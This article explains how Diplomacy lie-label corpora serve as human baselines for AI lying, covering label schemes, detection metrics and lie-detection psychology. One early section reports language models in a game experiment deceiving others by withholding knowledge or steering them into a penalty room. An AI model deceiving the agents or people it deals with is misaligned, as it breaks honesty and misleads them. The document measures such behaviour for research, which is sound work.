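# Human deception corpora from Diplomacy and other games as baselines for AI lying

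## What a lie label records in a game

A deception corpus is a collection of recorded conversations in which each message or speaker is labelled honest or deceptive. Such corpora are hard to make because people who lie in earnest rarely admit it. Games offer a way around this. Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020) point out in *It Takes Two to Lie* that users of dating sites will not willingly admit to their lies, while players of online games tend to revel in them. Several corpora come from Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and others come from party games such as Mafia, in which a hidden minority tries to pass for innocent.

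Researchers also use games to measure how often AI systems lie. An AI system's lie rate alone does not show whether the rate is high for that game, because people also lie in games that reward lying. A human lie rate from the same game, counted the same way, provides a baseline.

In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), four language models each chose among four rooms. Three rooms had food, and the fourth, a "death room", took a point from any model that entered. Only one model was told which room to avoid. That model behaved deceptively in 73% of runs, with rates for individual models ranging from 6% to 100%. No human played the informed role, so the experiment can't show whether 73% is high compared with people.

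### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer designed Diplomacy in the 1950s. Seven players each control one of the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. They draw countries at random, which is the only element of chance in the game according to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023).

The Diplomacy map has 34 supply centres, and a power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres, the other six powers start with three each, and twelve start unowned. The first power to control 18 wins. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province at a time, so an army attacking a defended province needs support from another unit next to that province. The supporting unit may well belong to another player, which is why players negotiate.

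Each turn of Diplomacy begins with negotiation. In face-to-face games, players have 30 minutes to negotiate before the first turn and 15 before each later one, and they make plans in private groups of two or three. They may say anything and even write agreements down, but no agreement is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for each unit, and all the players reveal their orders at the same time, so a player who is betrayed has no time to react. Online games can last a month, and players negotiate through private written messages, which researchers collect.

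Lying is so ordinary in Diplomacy that the rulebook includes a lie in one of its diagrams. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany has ordered an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin, so neither can move. The rulebook uses this example to explain blocked provinces and mentions the lie in parentheses.

### One exchange, four different facts

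In a hypothetical opening turn, Austria and Russia each have an army next to the empty province of Galicia. Austria sincerely tells Russia that its army will hold in Vienna this spring, and Russia believes it. An hour later, Germany passes on a rumour about Russian plans. Austria becomes nervous and orders the army into Galicia without messaging Russia again.

Meanwhile, Russia has sent Austria two messages. In the first, Russia says that Turkey has proposed a joint attack on Austria and that Russia has not accepted. This is true, but Russia plans to accept in the morning and wants Austria to see it as a friend until then. In the second, Russia says it has heard nothing from Italy, although the two have already agreed how to divide Austria's provinces. Austria believes both messages.

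| Message | What the sender intended | What the receiver believed | Was it true? | Did the sender keep a promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria's army will hold in Vienna | To be honest | Believed it | It matched Austria's plan at the time | No |
| Turkey made an offer and Russia has not accepted | To mislead | Believed it | Yes | No promise |
| Russia has heard nothing from Italy | To mislead | Believed it | No | No promise |

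The sender's intention, the receiver's belief, and the truth of a statement each need a different kind of evidence. Only the sender has direct access to the sender's intention, so Peskov and colleagues asked the players themselves instead of hiring annotators to guess. Receivers likewise have to report what they believed. Establishing whether a statement was true requires checking it against the state of the game and what other players were writing to each other.

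Promises are easier to check because the players' orders are on record. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied Cicero, Meta's 2022 AI system that plays Diplomacy against people in written English. They translated messages into moves to compare what players said with what they did. A commitment counts as broken if the promised move is missing from the player's final orders, for example if Austria promises to hold in Vienna but does not order it. They accept that a player can break a commitment by honest mistake, but they still class a silent change of mind as deception, even if the player never meant to deceive, because it leaves the listener planning around something false.

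### Lying and deceiving

Whether Austria lied depends on the definition of lying, which philosophers have long disputed. Under the standard definition, as Don Fallis gives it in *Lying and Deception*, a liar says something he or she believes to be false, with the intent to deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) splits the traditional definition into four conditions: the liar makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

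On this definition, a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is in the cemetery, sure that the man is hiding somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, but the prisoner has still lied. A lie also doesn't have to be believed, whereas on the usual view deception requires that someone end up with a false belief. The condition that a lie be aimed at another person has an odd consequence in games with computer players, because it means a player cannot lie to an opponent they take to be a mere machine. Some philosophers reject the condition for that sort of reason.

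People can deceive without lying in the traditional sense, by wearing a police uniform as a disguise, by keeping quiet, or by choosing an accurate statement that suggests something false. Philosophers call the last of these paltering, and Russia's message about the Turkish offer is an example. Austria's silence after its change of mind is harder to classify. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argued in 1977 that a person can deceive by letting someone keep a false belief, and can even deceive unintentionally. Their view gives some support to Wongkamjan and colleagues' use of the word "deception", though many philosophers use it only for what people do on purpose.

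The most serious objection to the traditional definition of lying is that a person can lie without intending to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson imagines a student who has cheated in an exam. The student knows that the dean knows this, but also that the dean punishes only students who confess, so he denies it, neither expecting nor wanting to be believed. This looks like a lie, yet the student is not trying to deceive anyone. Some philosophers reply that he does intend to deceive. Carson drops the intent requirement and asks instead whether the speaker vouches for the truth of the statement.

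That solution works poorly for games. Carson holds that two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their prices, and who know this about each other, do not vouch for what they say and so do not lie. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century jurist, thought that nobody can lie to a person who has expressly agreed to hear untruths. Diplomacy players know that the rules let everyone say anything, so a sceptic could conclude from either view that the game contains hardly any lies. The traditional definition works better here. A Diplomacy player who writes something false wants the reader to believe it, because the lie would not help otherwise, and the reader usually does believe it.

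The measured rate of deception can depend heavily on how widely deception is defined. Casey and colleagues count an informed model as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, so silence counts. Grok 4.6 mostly "withheld" (69% of its runs), meaning it kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another player in the death room. Other models mostly proposed the death room to another player, and a proposal is not strictly a statement. Only one of the 392 runs was categorized as a false statement about a room's safety or the model's own knowledge. Each run gets a single category, so some runs with a deadly proposal may also contain false statements. Still, 73% is a rate of deception in the wide sense, and the share of runs with an outright lie could be far smaller.

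### Sender label against receiver label

Peskov and colleagues told their players that a liar typically says what he or she knows to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener, which is close to the traditional definition. The players sent their messages through a bot, which forwarded a message only after the sender had marked it as truthful or as a lie (the sender label). The receiver then marked the same message in the same way (the receiver label). The players had no middle option, although people find it hard to call their own words a lie and would rather admit to degrees of deception. A long message that mixed truth with lies counted as a lie.

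The two labels together sort the messages into four kinds, and Peskov and colleagues gave each a name.

| | Receiver marks it true | Receiver marks it a lie |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender marks it true** | Straightforward | Cassandra |
| **Sender marks it a lie** | Deceived | Caught |

Cassandra, in Greek myth, uttered true prophecies that nobody believed.

Austria's promise to hold in Vienna is labelled Straightforward and stays so even after Austria breaks it, because the sender labels each message when sending it. Russia's denial about Italy is Deceived. The accurate message about Turkey could be either, depending on how strictly the Russian player reads the word "lie". Wongkamjan and colleagues used a broader standard, under which players marked hedging about alliances, broken commitments and anything else that felt deceptive. A lie rate from their games therefore does not measure quite the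 same behaviour as one from the 2020 games. Neither label records Austria's change of mind, because Austria sent no message about it.

In the files that Peskov and colleagues released as *diplomacy data*, a receiver label can be true, false or absent, and a message without one cannot be placed in the table.

### Measuring how many lies go unnoticed

Suppose players send 100 messages and mark 5 of them as lies. The lie rate, the share of messages that senders mark as lies, is 5%, about the same as in the 2020 Diplomacy games. Suppose also that the receivers mark 4 messages as lies and are right about one. All the numbers here except the 5% rate are invented.

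| | Receiver marks it true | Receiver marks it a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender marks it true** | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| **Sender marks it a lie** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The hit rate is the share of actual lies that the receivers mark as lies, here 1 in 5, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of true messages that they mark as lies, 3 in 95, or about 3%. Precision is the share of their suspicions that turn out to be right: they suspected 4 messages and 1 was a lie, which makes 25%. F1 combines precision with the hit rate in a single number, the harmonic mean of the two:

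$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{hit rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{hit rate}} = \frac{2 \times 0.25 \times 0.20}{0.25 + 0.20} \approx 0.22$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of hit rate and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a receiver gains little by marking nearly every message, or almost none, as a lie. If 5 of 100 messages were lies, a receiver who marked all 100 as lies would have a hit rate of 100%, a precision of 5%, and an F1 of about 0.10.

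Accuracy, the share of all messages that the receivers judge correctly, gives a very different impression because, when lies are rare, it mostly measures how often people accept true statements. The receivers in the table judged 92 true messages and 1 lie correctly, an accuracy of 93%, but a receiver who believed everything would score 95% and catch no lies.

Peskov and colleagues write that humans spot 88.3% of lies, but that figure is much more likely to be the accuracy over all messages, true ones included, because their own count of the lies that players caught is much lower. They warn that the figure sounds better than it is because lies are so scarce, and they use F1 for lies instead to compare people with lie-detecting programs.

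F1 also has the weakness that it depends on how common lies are in a game. If the same receivers, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, played a game in which 50 of the 100 messages were lies, they would catch 10 lies and wrongly suspect one or two true messages. Precision would rise from 25% to about 86% and F1 from 0.22 to 0.32, although the receivers would be no better at telling lies from the truth. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are safer to compare across games with different lie rates.

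## The 2020 Diplomacy dataset and its five percent lie rate

The 5% lie rate in the worked example above comes from twelve online games of Diplomacy that Peskov and colleagues organised, and others have since used it as the human rate for the game. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a program that warns players about suspicious offers and tested it on Diplomacy games that had no sender labels. They used 5% as a guide to how many messages should be lies. A rival program based on a language model flagged 41% of the messages, which they judged far too many. The exact human rate hardly matters when the gap is that wide, but it would matter a great deal in judging an AI system that lied in 8% or 10% of its messages.

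### How the players produced the labels

The players entered their moves on Backstabbr, a website that hosts Diplomacy games and works out the result of each turn. They negotiated on Discord, a group-messaging platform, through the bot that collected their labels. The bot also copied the state of the board from Backstabbr, so the dataset includes the season of each message and how many supply centres the two players held at the time.

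Seven players make 21 pairs, so each game has 21 private conversations. The twelve games contain 17,289 messages, about 1,440 per game, or 206 per player in each game. Most are short, with an average of 21 words in the nine games that Peskov and colleagues used to train lie-detecting programs, though a few run to several paragraphs. Early in one game, the player playing Italy sent Germany a plan so long that it crashed the test version of the bot, and that message is missing from the data.

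The players saw a definition of lying from a 1966 article by Frederick Siegler, which covers saying what one knows to be false. Peskov and colleagues describe the on-screen choice more broadly, as one between a truthful message and a message intended to deceive, and they count strategic omissions as deception. A player who sent a true but misleading message could therefore justify either label.

At least one player interpreted lying broadly. The same Italy marked three messages as lies: a thank-you to Germany, a remark about being away for a few hours, and a question about whether to support an attack on Brest. A question can't be a false statement, but all three messages were part of Italy's pretense of friendship toward Germany.

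Peskov and colleagues wanted players who cared about the game, so they recruited top-ranked players and community leaders from the online platforms, tournament veterans who had played more than 100 games, and some keen beginners. The average participant had played more than 50 games. About 80% were male, 95% spoke English as their main language, and their ages ran from 18 to 64. Before playing, participants rated their own abilities, and on average they rated themselves as above-average liars. The researchers invited back people who participated actively, labelled their messages and did well, so some players appear in more than one game.

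People play Diplomacy without being paid, and the researchers didn't want money to change how they lied. Most of the pay therefore depended on finishing the game, which earned a player at least $40. The winner received another $24, and players who agreed on a draw could split that amount. Another $10 went to whoever told the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender marked as lies and the receiver believed. The researchers kept this prize small because a player could try to win it by marking every message as a lie. They also watched the games in progress for anyone who marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies, and found nobody.

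### How many messages were lies

Peskov and colleagues report that close to 5% of messages in the whole dataset are lies. In the nine training games, 591 of 13,132 messages (4.5%) were lies. Receivers in those games suspected 566 messages, but few of these were lies.

Published counts of the lies in all twelve games differ slightly. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2025) report 842 lies, or 4.9% of messages. *UNIDECOR* (Velutharambath and Klinger, 2023), which merges the dataset with 13 other collections of truthful and deceptive text, reports 887, or 5.1%. Both start from 17,289 messages, so the 45 extra lies must come from how they counted or which copy of the data they used. The lower count may leave out lies that the receiver never labelled. The 45 lies are 5% of 887, which would be consistent with Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for HateOffensive*. Despite its title, the card describes this dataset,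 and it lists under 10% of messages as lacking a receiver label.

| Games | Messages | Lies | Lie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine training games | 13,132 | 591 | 4.5% |
| Two test games | 2,475 | 207 | 8.4% |
| All twelve, as counted by Wongkamjan and colleagues | 17,289 | 842 | 4.9% |
| All twelve, as counted by Velutharambath and Klinger | 17,289 | 887 | 5.1% |

*PU-Lie* (Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues, 2025) gives a lie rate of 4.5% for all twelve games, but that is the rate for the training games. The paper also reverses the meaning of the codes in the files, where "true" means that the sender marked the message as truthful. Taken literally, its description would imply that Diplomacy players lie 95% of the time.

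### How much the games differ

The lie rate in the two test games is nearly double that in the training games. Their 2,475 messages contain 207 lies. At the training games' rate of 4.5%, one would expect about 111, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 20 or so. Peskov and colleagues used these messages to compare the receivers' judgements with those of a program, so the count probably leaves out messages that receivers never labelled, and the rate for the two complete games may be a little different. The three games outside the training set contain 251 or 296 lies in 4,157 messages, depending on whose total is right, which is a rate of 6.0% or 7.1%.

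The dataset's 17,289 messages come from only twelve games with 84 seats, and some people filled more than one seat. Players in the same game also react to each other, and one determined liar can shift the whole game's lie rate. If six players each lie in 4% of their messages and the seventh lies in 20%, which is about the limit the researchers were watching for, the game's lie rate is 6.3%, assuming all seven write equally often. A baseline from this dataset is therefore better given as a range than as a single figure. The average player marked about ten messages per game as lies, but the lies were spread very unevenly.

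Lies were unevenly distributed. In one game, senders marked 8% of messages as lies. Many of these came in 1907, the game's seventh year, when Italy had grown too strong for the others to contain. Italy proposed that all five surviving players share a draw, lied to each of the other four separately about wanting one, and then attacked.

The researchers print Italy's conversation with Germany in full. Neither player marked a lie in the first 130 or so messages, while Italy was advising Germany, a complete beginner, on how to survive. Italy then lied occasionally, and much more often once the two had agreed to attack England. At one point Italy told Germany that it had never lied to it during the game, and marked that message as a lie. When Germany accused Italy of playing its neighbours off against each other, Italy protested indignantly in eight consecutive messages, all of which it marked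 as lies and Germany believed.

An AI system that plays only the opening years, or talks mainly to distant countries it has no quarrel with, should not be expected to lie at the same rate as people who play a game to the end.

### Which way the design moves the rate

The $10 prize probably raised the lie rate, by encouraging players to tell more lies, to use the label more freely, or both. Freer labeling seems more likely to have affected the numbers, because senders faced no penalty for marking a doubtful message as a lie. The receiver was very likely to believe the message anyway, and each believed "lie" counted towards the prize. Italy, who marked a thank-you as a lie, did win the $10 in that game, but we can't tell from the labels whether this player was after the money or simply regarded the whole conversation as a pretence. Still, $10 for one player in seven is a small reward for a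 game that can last a month, and these people would have played for free.

Having to label each message before sending it probably lowered the lie rate. Players wrote about 200 messages a game, and "truth" is the easy answer for someone in a hurry. Calling one's own words a lie is also uncomfortable, so some players may have rewritten a lie as something misleading but accurate, and others may have labelled doubtful cases as true. With no middle option, players who disliked the word "lie" may also have labelled their half-truths "truth". Labelling could conceivably have raised the rate instead, by reminding players that the researchers were studying lies. Peskov and colleagues had no comparison group that played without labelling, so the size of either effect is unknown.

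A long message with one lie in it counts as a lie, so the rate is higher than it would be if each statement were counted separately. Velutharambath and Klinger calculate that the average message in the dataset has 1.7 sentences. If each lying message contained exactly one lying sentence, only about 3% of sentences would be lies. But players of online games also split what they have to say across several messages. Italy's protest counted as eight lies, where a single long letter would have counted as one.

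Small talk lowers the lie rate because such messages nearly always count as truthful. The conversation between Italy and Germany, for example, includes "Ha!", "Thumbs up!", a smiley and a link to a clip from *Seinfeld*. A language model that told the same lies in the same number of substantive messages, but never chatted, would have a higher lie rate than the human players.

It is harder to tell how self-selection affected the lie rate. People who love a game of betrayal and consider themselves good liars presumably lie in it more readily than a random group of adults would, and inviting successful players back may have strengthened this tendency if lying helps people win. But veterans also have reputations to protect, because they will meet the same opponents again. Italy told Germany that it was known in the hobby for sincerity and that this had always served it well. Italy marked that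 message as a lie, but the reasoning is sound and would make an honest style attractive to regular players. Self-selection is not a problem for a comparison with an AI system that plays Diplomacy against people like these, because they are the right comparison group, but it is a problem if someone treats 5% as a rate for people in general.

Monitoring for players who marked too many lies can only have lowered the lie rate, and probably by very little. No player exceeded the limit, so the monitoring removed no data, though players who knew about it might have held back. The researchers don't describe a similar check for players who marked everything as true.

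Some deception in the dataset was not labeled as lying. While quarreling with Italy, Germany confessed that it had earlier coaxed Italy into revealing its plans so that Germany could pass them on to France. Germany had marked none of its messages from that period as lies. This was correct under the definition the players saw, since asking an ally about its plans is not a false statement. Italy, however, marked even its questions as lies when it meant to mislead. The two players thus applied different standards, but the dataset records their messages under the same two labels.

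None of these effects has been measured, so they can't be added up into a corrected rate. The ones that lowered the rate (the easy default, the reluctance to say "lie", the small talk and the silent deceptions) affected nearly every player all the time. The main one that raised it was a small prize that only one player per game could win. The 5% figure therefore seems more likely to understate how much the players deceived each other than to overstate it.

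### What the players lied about

The labels mark a message as a lie without recording what was false in it. In 2025, Wongkamjan and colleagues used short lists of keywords to sort the lies by topic, because their program could judge only offers that involved specific moves and they needed to find lies of that type. They checked the categories in order and put each message in the first one whose keywords it contained. Messages that matched no category became "Other".

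| Category | Keywords | Lies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 |
| Feigning trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 |
| Withholding information | no idea, not sure | 24 |
| Other | none of the above | 459 |

The five rows add up to 824, but Wongkamjan and colleagues give the total as 842. No lie should be missing, since "Other" includes every lie without a keyword. Most likely, someone swapped the last two digits. The four named categories contain 365 lies and "Other" contains 459. If "Other" had been calculated from a total of 842, it would be 477. If 824 is the right total, the dataset's lie rate is 4.8%, which is almost unchanged, but the gap between the total and Velutharambath and Klinger's 887 is a little wider.

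The categories need more caution than the arithmetic. Their order affects the classification, so an apology that mentions a support order counts as a deceptive move, whatever the lie was about. Some of the examples that Wongkamjan and colleagues print fit their headings badly. One player claims to be guarding Marseilles, Paris and Belgium, so that the receiver has no chance of taking a supply centre. This is a claim about moves, but it counts as withholding information because the message starts with "Not sure". Another player demands the return of a supply centre as a condition of trust, and this counts as feigned loyalty because the message contains the word "trust".

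"Other" certainly contains lies about moves too. The University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* page, which offers the data for download, shows a short conversation in which Russia proposes an alliance to Turkey and then accepts Turkey's idea of a demilitarised zone in the Black Sea. Russia marked both messages as lies, Turkey believed them, and by the end Russia was apologising for stabbing Turkey. A promise to stay out of a sea is a promise about moves, but neither message contains any of the keywords, so both would count as "Other". Italy's "Consider it done", a lie in reply to Germany's request to support an attack, would also count as "Other".

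The 286 deceptive moves, about a third of all the lies, are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate. The true share matters for comparisons with AI systems because researchers can check lies about moves against the orders a player submits. If it is a half or more, broken commitments cover much of what human players mean by lying. If it is nearer a third, most human lies are about something else, such as friendship, what another player said, or whether a player would settle for a draw, and researchers can't detect them from orders. Finding the true share would require reading the 459 messages under "Other".

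### Betrayal without sender labels

Before 2020, researchers studying deception in Diplomacy had to infer it from the moves. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) used 249 games with 145,000 messages from two online platforms, far more material than Peskov and colleagues had, but the players had not labelled any of it.

Niculae and colleagues began with support orders, which are the clearest evidence in the game that one player is helping another. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other in an unbroken exchange of at least two acts, spanning at least three seasons, with no gap of more than five seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended with at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion or support for the other player's enemy. Whoever committed the first hostile act was the betrayer. They ignored ambiguous moves, because allies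 sometimes send units into the same empty province to keep it empty.

"Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal", a 2015 study of Diplomacy games, found that friendships turned into hostility about five times as often as the reverse. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, and one that had lasted ten seasons or more had a 23% chance. These figures describe relationships, so they can't be compared with the 2020 dataset's lie rate, which is 5% of messages.

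Niculae and colleagues matched each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted, to look for warning signs in the messages. The future betrayers wrote more positively than players in the lasting friendships, and talked less about future plans than their victims did. The differences were small. A program that used them could distinguish seasons of friendships that ended in betrayal from seasons of lasting ones 57% of the time, against 52% by chance. About half the friendships that Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) released are betrayals because of the matching, so they can't be used to estimate how common betrayal is.

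The moves also give little evidence of when a player began lying, or whether they lied at all. A player who changes their mind on the last evening and writes nothing, like Austria in the earlier example, counts as a betrayer without having lied. A player who lies for several seasons but keeps sending support counts as a friend throughout. A player who senses an attack coming and strikes first also counts as the betrayer under the rules. The 2020 dataset avoids this problem by using labels from the senders.

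The older games are still useful for judging the 5% because their players wrote fewer, longer messages. They exchanged about 580 messages per game, compared with 1,440 in the 2020 games. Of their messages with at least one full sentence, more than half had five or more, while the 2020 average was 1.7 sentences per message. The 2020 games contain about 70 lies each. If those players had told the same lies in 580 longer messages, with no more than one lie per message, the lie rate would have been 12%.

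## Which lies the receivers noticed

In the nine training games of the 2020 dataset, receivers believed most of the lies and suspected many true messages, even though they were experienced players. They marked 566 messages as lies and senders marked 591, which gives similar lie rates of 4.3% and 4.5%, but the two sets are largely different messages. Peskov and colleagues show this for the training games in a bar chart. For the two test games, they give enough numbers to rebuild the whole table of sender and receiver labels.

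### Rebuilding the table for the test games

The test games contain 2,475 messages, and senders marked 207 of them as lies. Peskov and colleagues count how many of those lies the receivers caught and how many their best lie-detecting program caught.

| | Program caught it | Program missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Receiver caught it** | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| **Receiver missed it** | 28 | 137 | 165 |
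| **Total** | 38 | 169 | 207 |

The receivers noticed 42 of the 207 lies, or 20%. With so few lies, chance could shift that figure by about five percentage points either way.

The number of true messages that receivers wrongly suspected follows from their F1 score, which Peskov and colleagues give as 22.5 out of 100. In terms of counts, F1 for lies is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{wrongly suspected}}$$

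With 42 lies caught, 165 missed and $W$ true messages wrongly suspected, this becomes

$$0.225 = \frac{84}{84 + 165 + W}$$

which gives a $W$ of about 124. (Because of rounding it could also be 125, which changes nothing below.) The rest is subtraction.

| | Receiver marks it true | Receiver marks it a lie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender marks it true** | 2,144 | 124 | 2,268 |
| **Sender marks it a lie** | 165 | 42 | 207 |
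| **Total** | 2,309 | 166 | 2,475 |

Receivers mistook 124 of 2,268 true messages for lies, a false-alarm rate of 5.5%. They judged 2,186 of all 2,475 messages correctly (88.3%), including 2,144 true messages and 42 lies.

The paper reports that humans spotted 88.3% of lies, but that figure is their accuracy over all messages. At that rate, receivers would have caught about 183 lies, whereas the paper counts 42. Peskov's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Gathering Language Data Using Experts*, repeats both the sentence and the count, so the contradiction remains. Quoting 88.3% as a hit rate makes the players look more than four times as good at catching lies as they were. A receiver who believed every message in these two games would have had an accuracy of 91.6%.

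The rebuilt table also matches the macro F1 that Peskov and colleagues report for the receivers, which is the plain average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for true messages. The table gives an F1 of 0.225 for lies and 0.937 for true messages, which average 0.581, and the paper reports 58.1 out of 100. That score was not used to rebuild the table, so the match would be unlikely if the counts were wrong.

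In *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) scored the released receiver labels against the sender labels for the 915 messages that the winner of one test game sent or received. They got an F1 for lies of 0.247, close to the original 0.225, and a macro F1 of 0.556. These scores imply that receivers judged only about 77% of the messages correctly. This may be because the winner's conversations contained disproportionately many lies, or because messages without a receiver label counted as errors. The recomputed F1 supports the published one, but it doesn't confirm the individual cells of the table.

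### What gave the lies away

Receivers did better than chance. If they had picked their 166 suspected messages at random from the 2,475, about 14 would have been lies, a third of the number they caught.

The ten lies that both the receivers and the program caught tend to be specific, as in the printed example, "I might be able to support you to Munich." Half of these lies contain the word "support", which rarely appears in the other three groups. A promise of support names units and provinces, so the receiver can consider whether the move makes sense for the player offering it.

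Receivers also caught 32 lies that the program missed. One was a denial: "Don't believe Turkey, I said nothing of the sort." Nothing in those words shows that they are false, but the receiver was also talking to Turkey, while the program had access to only the one conversation. Peskov and colleagues think this explains many of the lies that people caught and the program didn't. Receivers could also remember what a player had done on the board. In one game, after Russia broke two promises in a row, the other players judged its excuses and apologies to be lies.

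In one of the 28 lies that only the program caught, a player apologized for an earlier attack, then proposed a plan to stop France so that everyone could share a draw. Peskov and colleagues conclude that players fall for long apologies, promises of lasting alliance, and claims that some other country is spreading false stories. But the denial about Turkey was a claim of that last kind, and the receiver caught it. Each group has only about 30 lies, so these patterns are better treated as impressions from reading than as measured tendencies.

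Most lies, 137 of the 207, got past both. They are ordinary messages, such as a plan to play "fairly aggressive against England" that ends with a request for help. Warmth seems to be a poor guide to whether a message is honest. One player believed the lie "You, sir, are a terrific ally." Another didn't believe a sender who sincerely swore to message nobody else until the two of them had a plan.

Receivers and the program may have relied on different cues. Their catches overlapped on 10 lies, compared with about 8 expected if the catches had been unrelated. The program could also use context. France falsely told Austria that it was worried about an alliance between Russia and Turkey, and Austria believed it. A version of the program that read only that message missed the lie too, but a version that also read an earlier question about whether Austria and Turkey were cooperating caught it.

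### One liar and one receiver

Italy's long conversation with Germany shows that a receiver may notice few lies even after becoming suspicious. Italy marked about 50 of its messages to Germany as lies, and Germany marked only one of them as a lie. In that message, Italy gave its word that it did not know England's plans and had not asked about them. Germany had just said that England's latest message hinted at an understanding between England and Italy, so the suspicion came from a third player. Germany believed Italy's next message, another lie on the same subject.

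Near the end, Germany revealed that England had been forwarding it Italy's most incriminating messages, from which Germany knew that Italy was giving England its moves. Germany's labels barely reflect this knowledge. When Italy wrote that it had been honest because it thought of the two of them as partners, Germany marked the message as true and then sent a furious reply listing Italy's deceptions. Germany may have believed that sentence, but it seems at least as likely that it chose the label quickly and gave its considered judgement in the reply.

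Two other messages in the conversation carry a receiver's "lie" label, and both labels look like jokes. Italy announced that it would give a thumbs down to Germany's remark about brewing lagers, though it did not think Germany had meant to deceive. Germany marked Italy's "You are my favorite" as a lie "because clearly austria is your favorite". If players in other conversations joked the same way, some of the 124 false alarms in the test games were not suspicions. One conversation isn't enough to estimate how many, but it suggests that the labels miss some real doubts and include some pretend ones.

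### Why people believe most of what they read

Psychologists found a similar pattern long before these games. In most experiments, people recognise true statements better than lies because they tend to believe what they hear. Timothy Levine, Hee Sun Park and Steven McCornack named this the veracity effect in 1999. Overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the share of statements that are true.

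Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, explains the effect with his truth-default theory. It holds that people passively accept statements without weighing each one, and consider deception only when something triggers the thought, such as a motive to lie, a clash with known facts, or a researcher's question. Without a trigger, Levine argues, people catch almost no lies. His favourite evidence comes from psychology experiments, where researchers often plant an assistant who poses as a participant. Real participants almost never suspect the impostor.

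Levine doesn't regard this default as a defect, because most of what people say to each other is honest and someone who doubted all of it would lose more than they gained. The same reasoning applies to Diplomacy, where a player who wrongly distrusts an honest ally can lose the support that an attack needs. In the test games, receivers were 3.7 times as likely to suspect a lie as to suspect a true message. At that ratio, if 5% of messages were lies, about 84% of the messages that receivers suspected would still be true.

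The psychologist Chris Street disputes the idea that people believe others by default. In his account, the Adaptive Lie Detector, people usually have very little to go on when judging a single statement, so they make an informed guess from the context. By this reasoning, someone who believes nearly everything in an honest setting is guessing sensibly and would guess differently in a less honest one.

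The two accounts differ on whether suspicion should rise when lying becomes more common. In the training games, 4.5% of messages were lies and receivers suspected 4.3% of all messages. In the test games, the figures were 8.4% and 6.7%. This gives Street some support, since receivers who faced more lies were more suspicious. But in Italy's game, 8% of messages were lies and receivers suspected only 3%, and the suspected messages were rarely the lies. Italy's opponents believed its false offer of a shared draw even though it had already betrayed England. Twelve games with overlapping players are too few to show which theory is right. Levine (2026), in *Automated Trust*, still defends truth-default theory and now applies it to how people deal with AI and misinformation.

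### Why the laboratory figure of 54% does not carry over

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the true statements.

*Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) describes the usual lie-detection study. Researchers film participants, typically college students, making truthful or deliberately false statements about their attitudes or something they have witnessed. Other participants watch the recordings and judge whether each statement is true. Usually half of the statements are lies.

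Compared with 54%, the 88.3% from Diplomacy looks like a triumph of expertise. Most of the difference comes from the number of lies. If $p$ is the share of statements that are lies, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p \times \text{hit rate} + (1 - p) \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

The table applies this formula to both groups, with hit and false-alarm rates fixed at 47% and 39% for the laboratory judges and at 20.3% and 5.5% for the Diplomacy receivers.

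| Share of statements that are lies | Accuracy of Diplomacy receivers | Accuracy of laboratory judges |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91% | 60% |
| 8.4% (the test games) | 88% | 60% |
| 50% (the usual laboratory test) | 57% | 54% |

With as many lies as truths, the Diplomacy receivers would score 57%, barely above the laboratory average.

The laboratory rates also don't describe what happens in Diplomacy. In a game where 5 of every 100 messages were lies, a player who behaved like the average laboratory judge would suspect 39 of every 100, and 37 of those would be true. A player that suspicious could hardly keep an ally, and real players suspected only 4 to 7 messages in 100.

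The accuracy figures also hide the fact that the Diplomacy receivers were probably better at telling lies from truths. Signal detection theory, which separates a judge's skill from their general readiness to say "lie", measures skill as

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A judge who can't tell lies from truths at all scores 0. The receivers in the test games score about 0.77. Bond and DePaulo's averages give about 0.20, and Levine puts the effect in laboratory studies at about 0.4. So the players had roughly two to four times the skill of laboratory judges by this measure, and still missed four lies in five, because they seldom said "lie".

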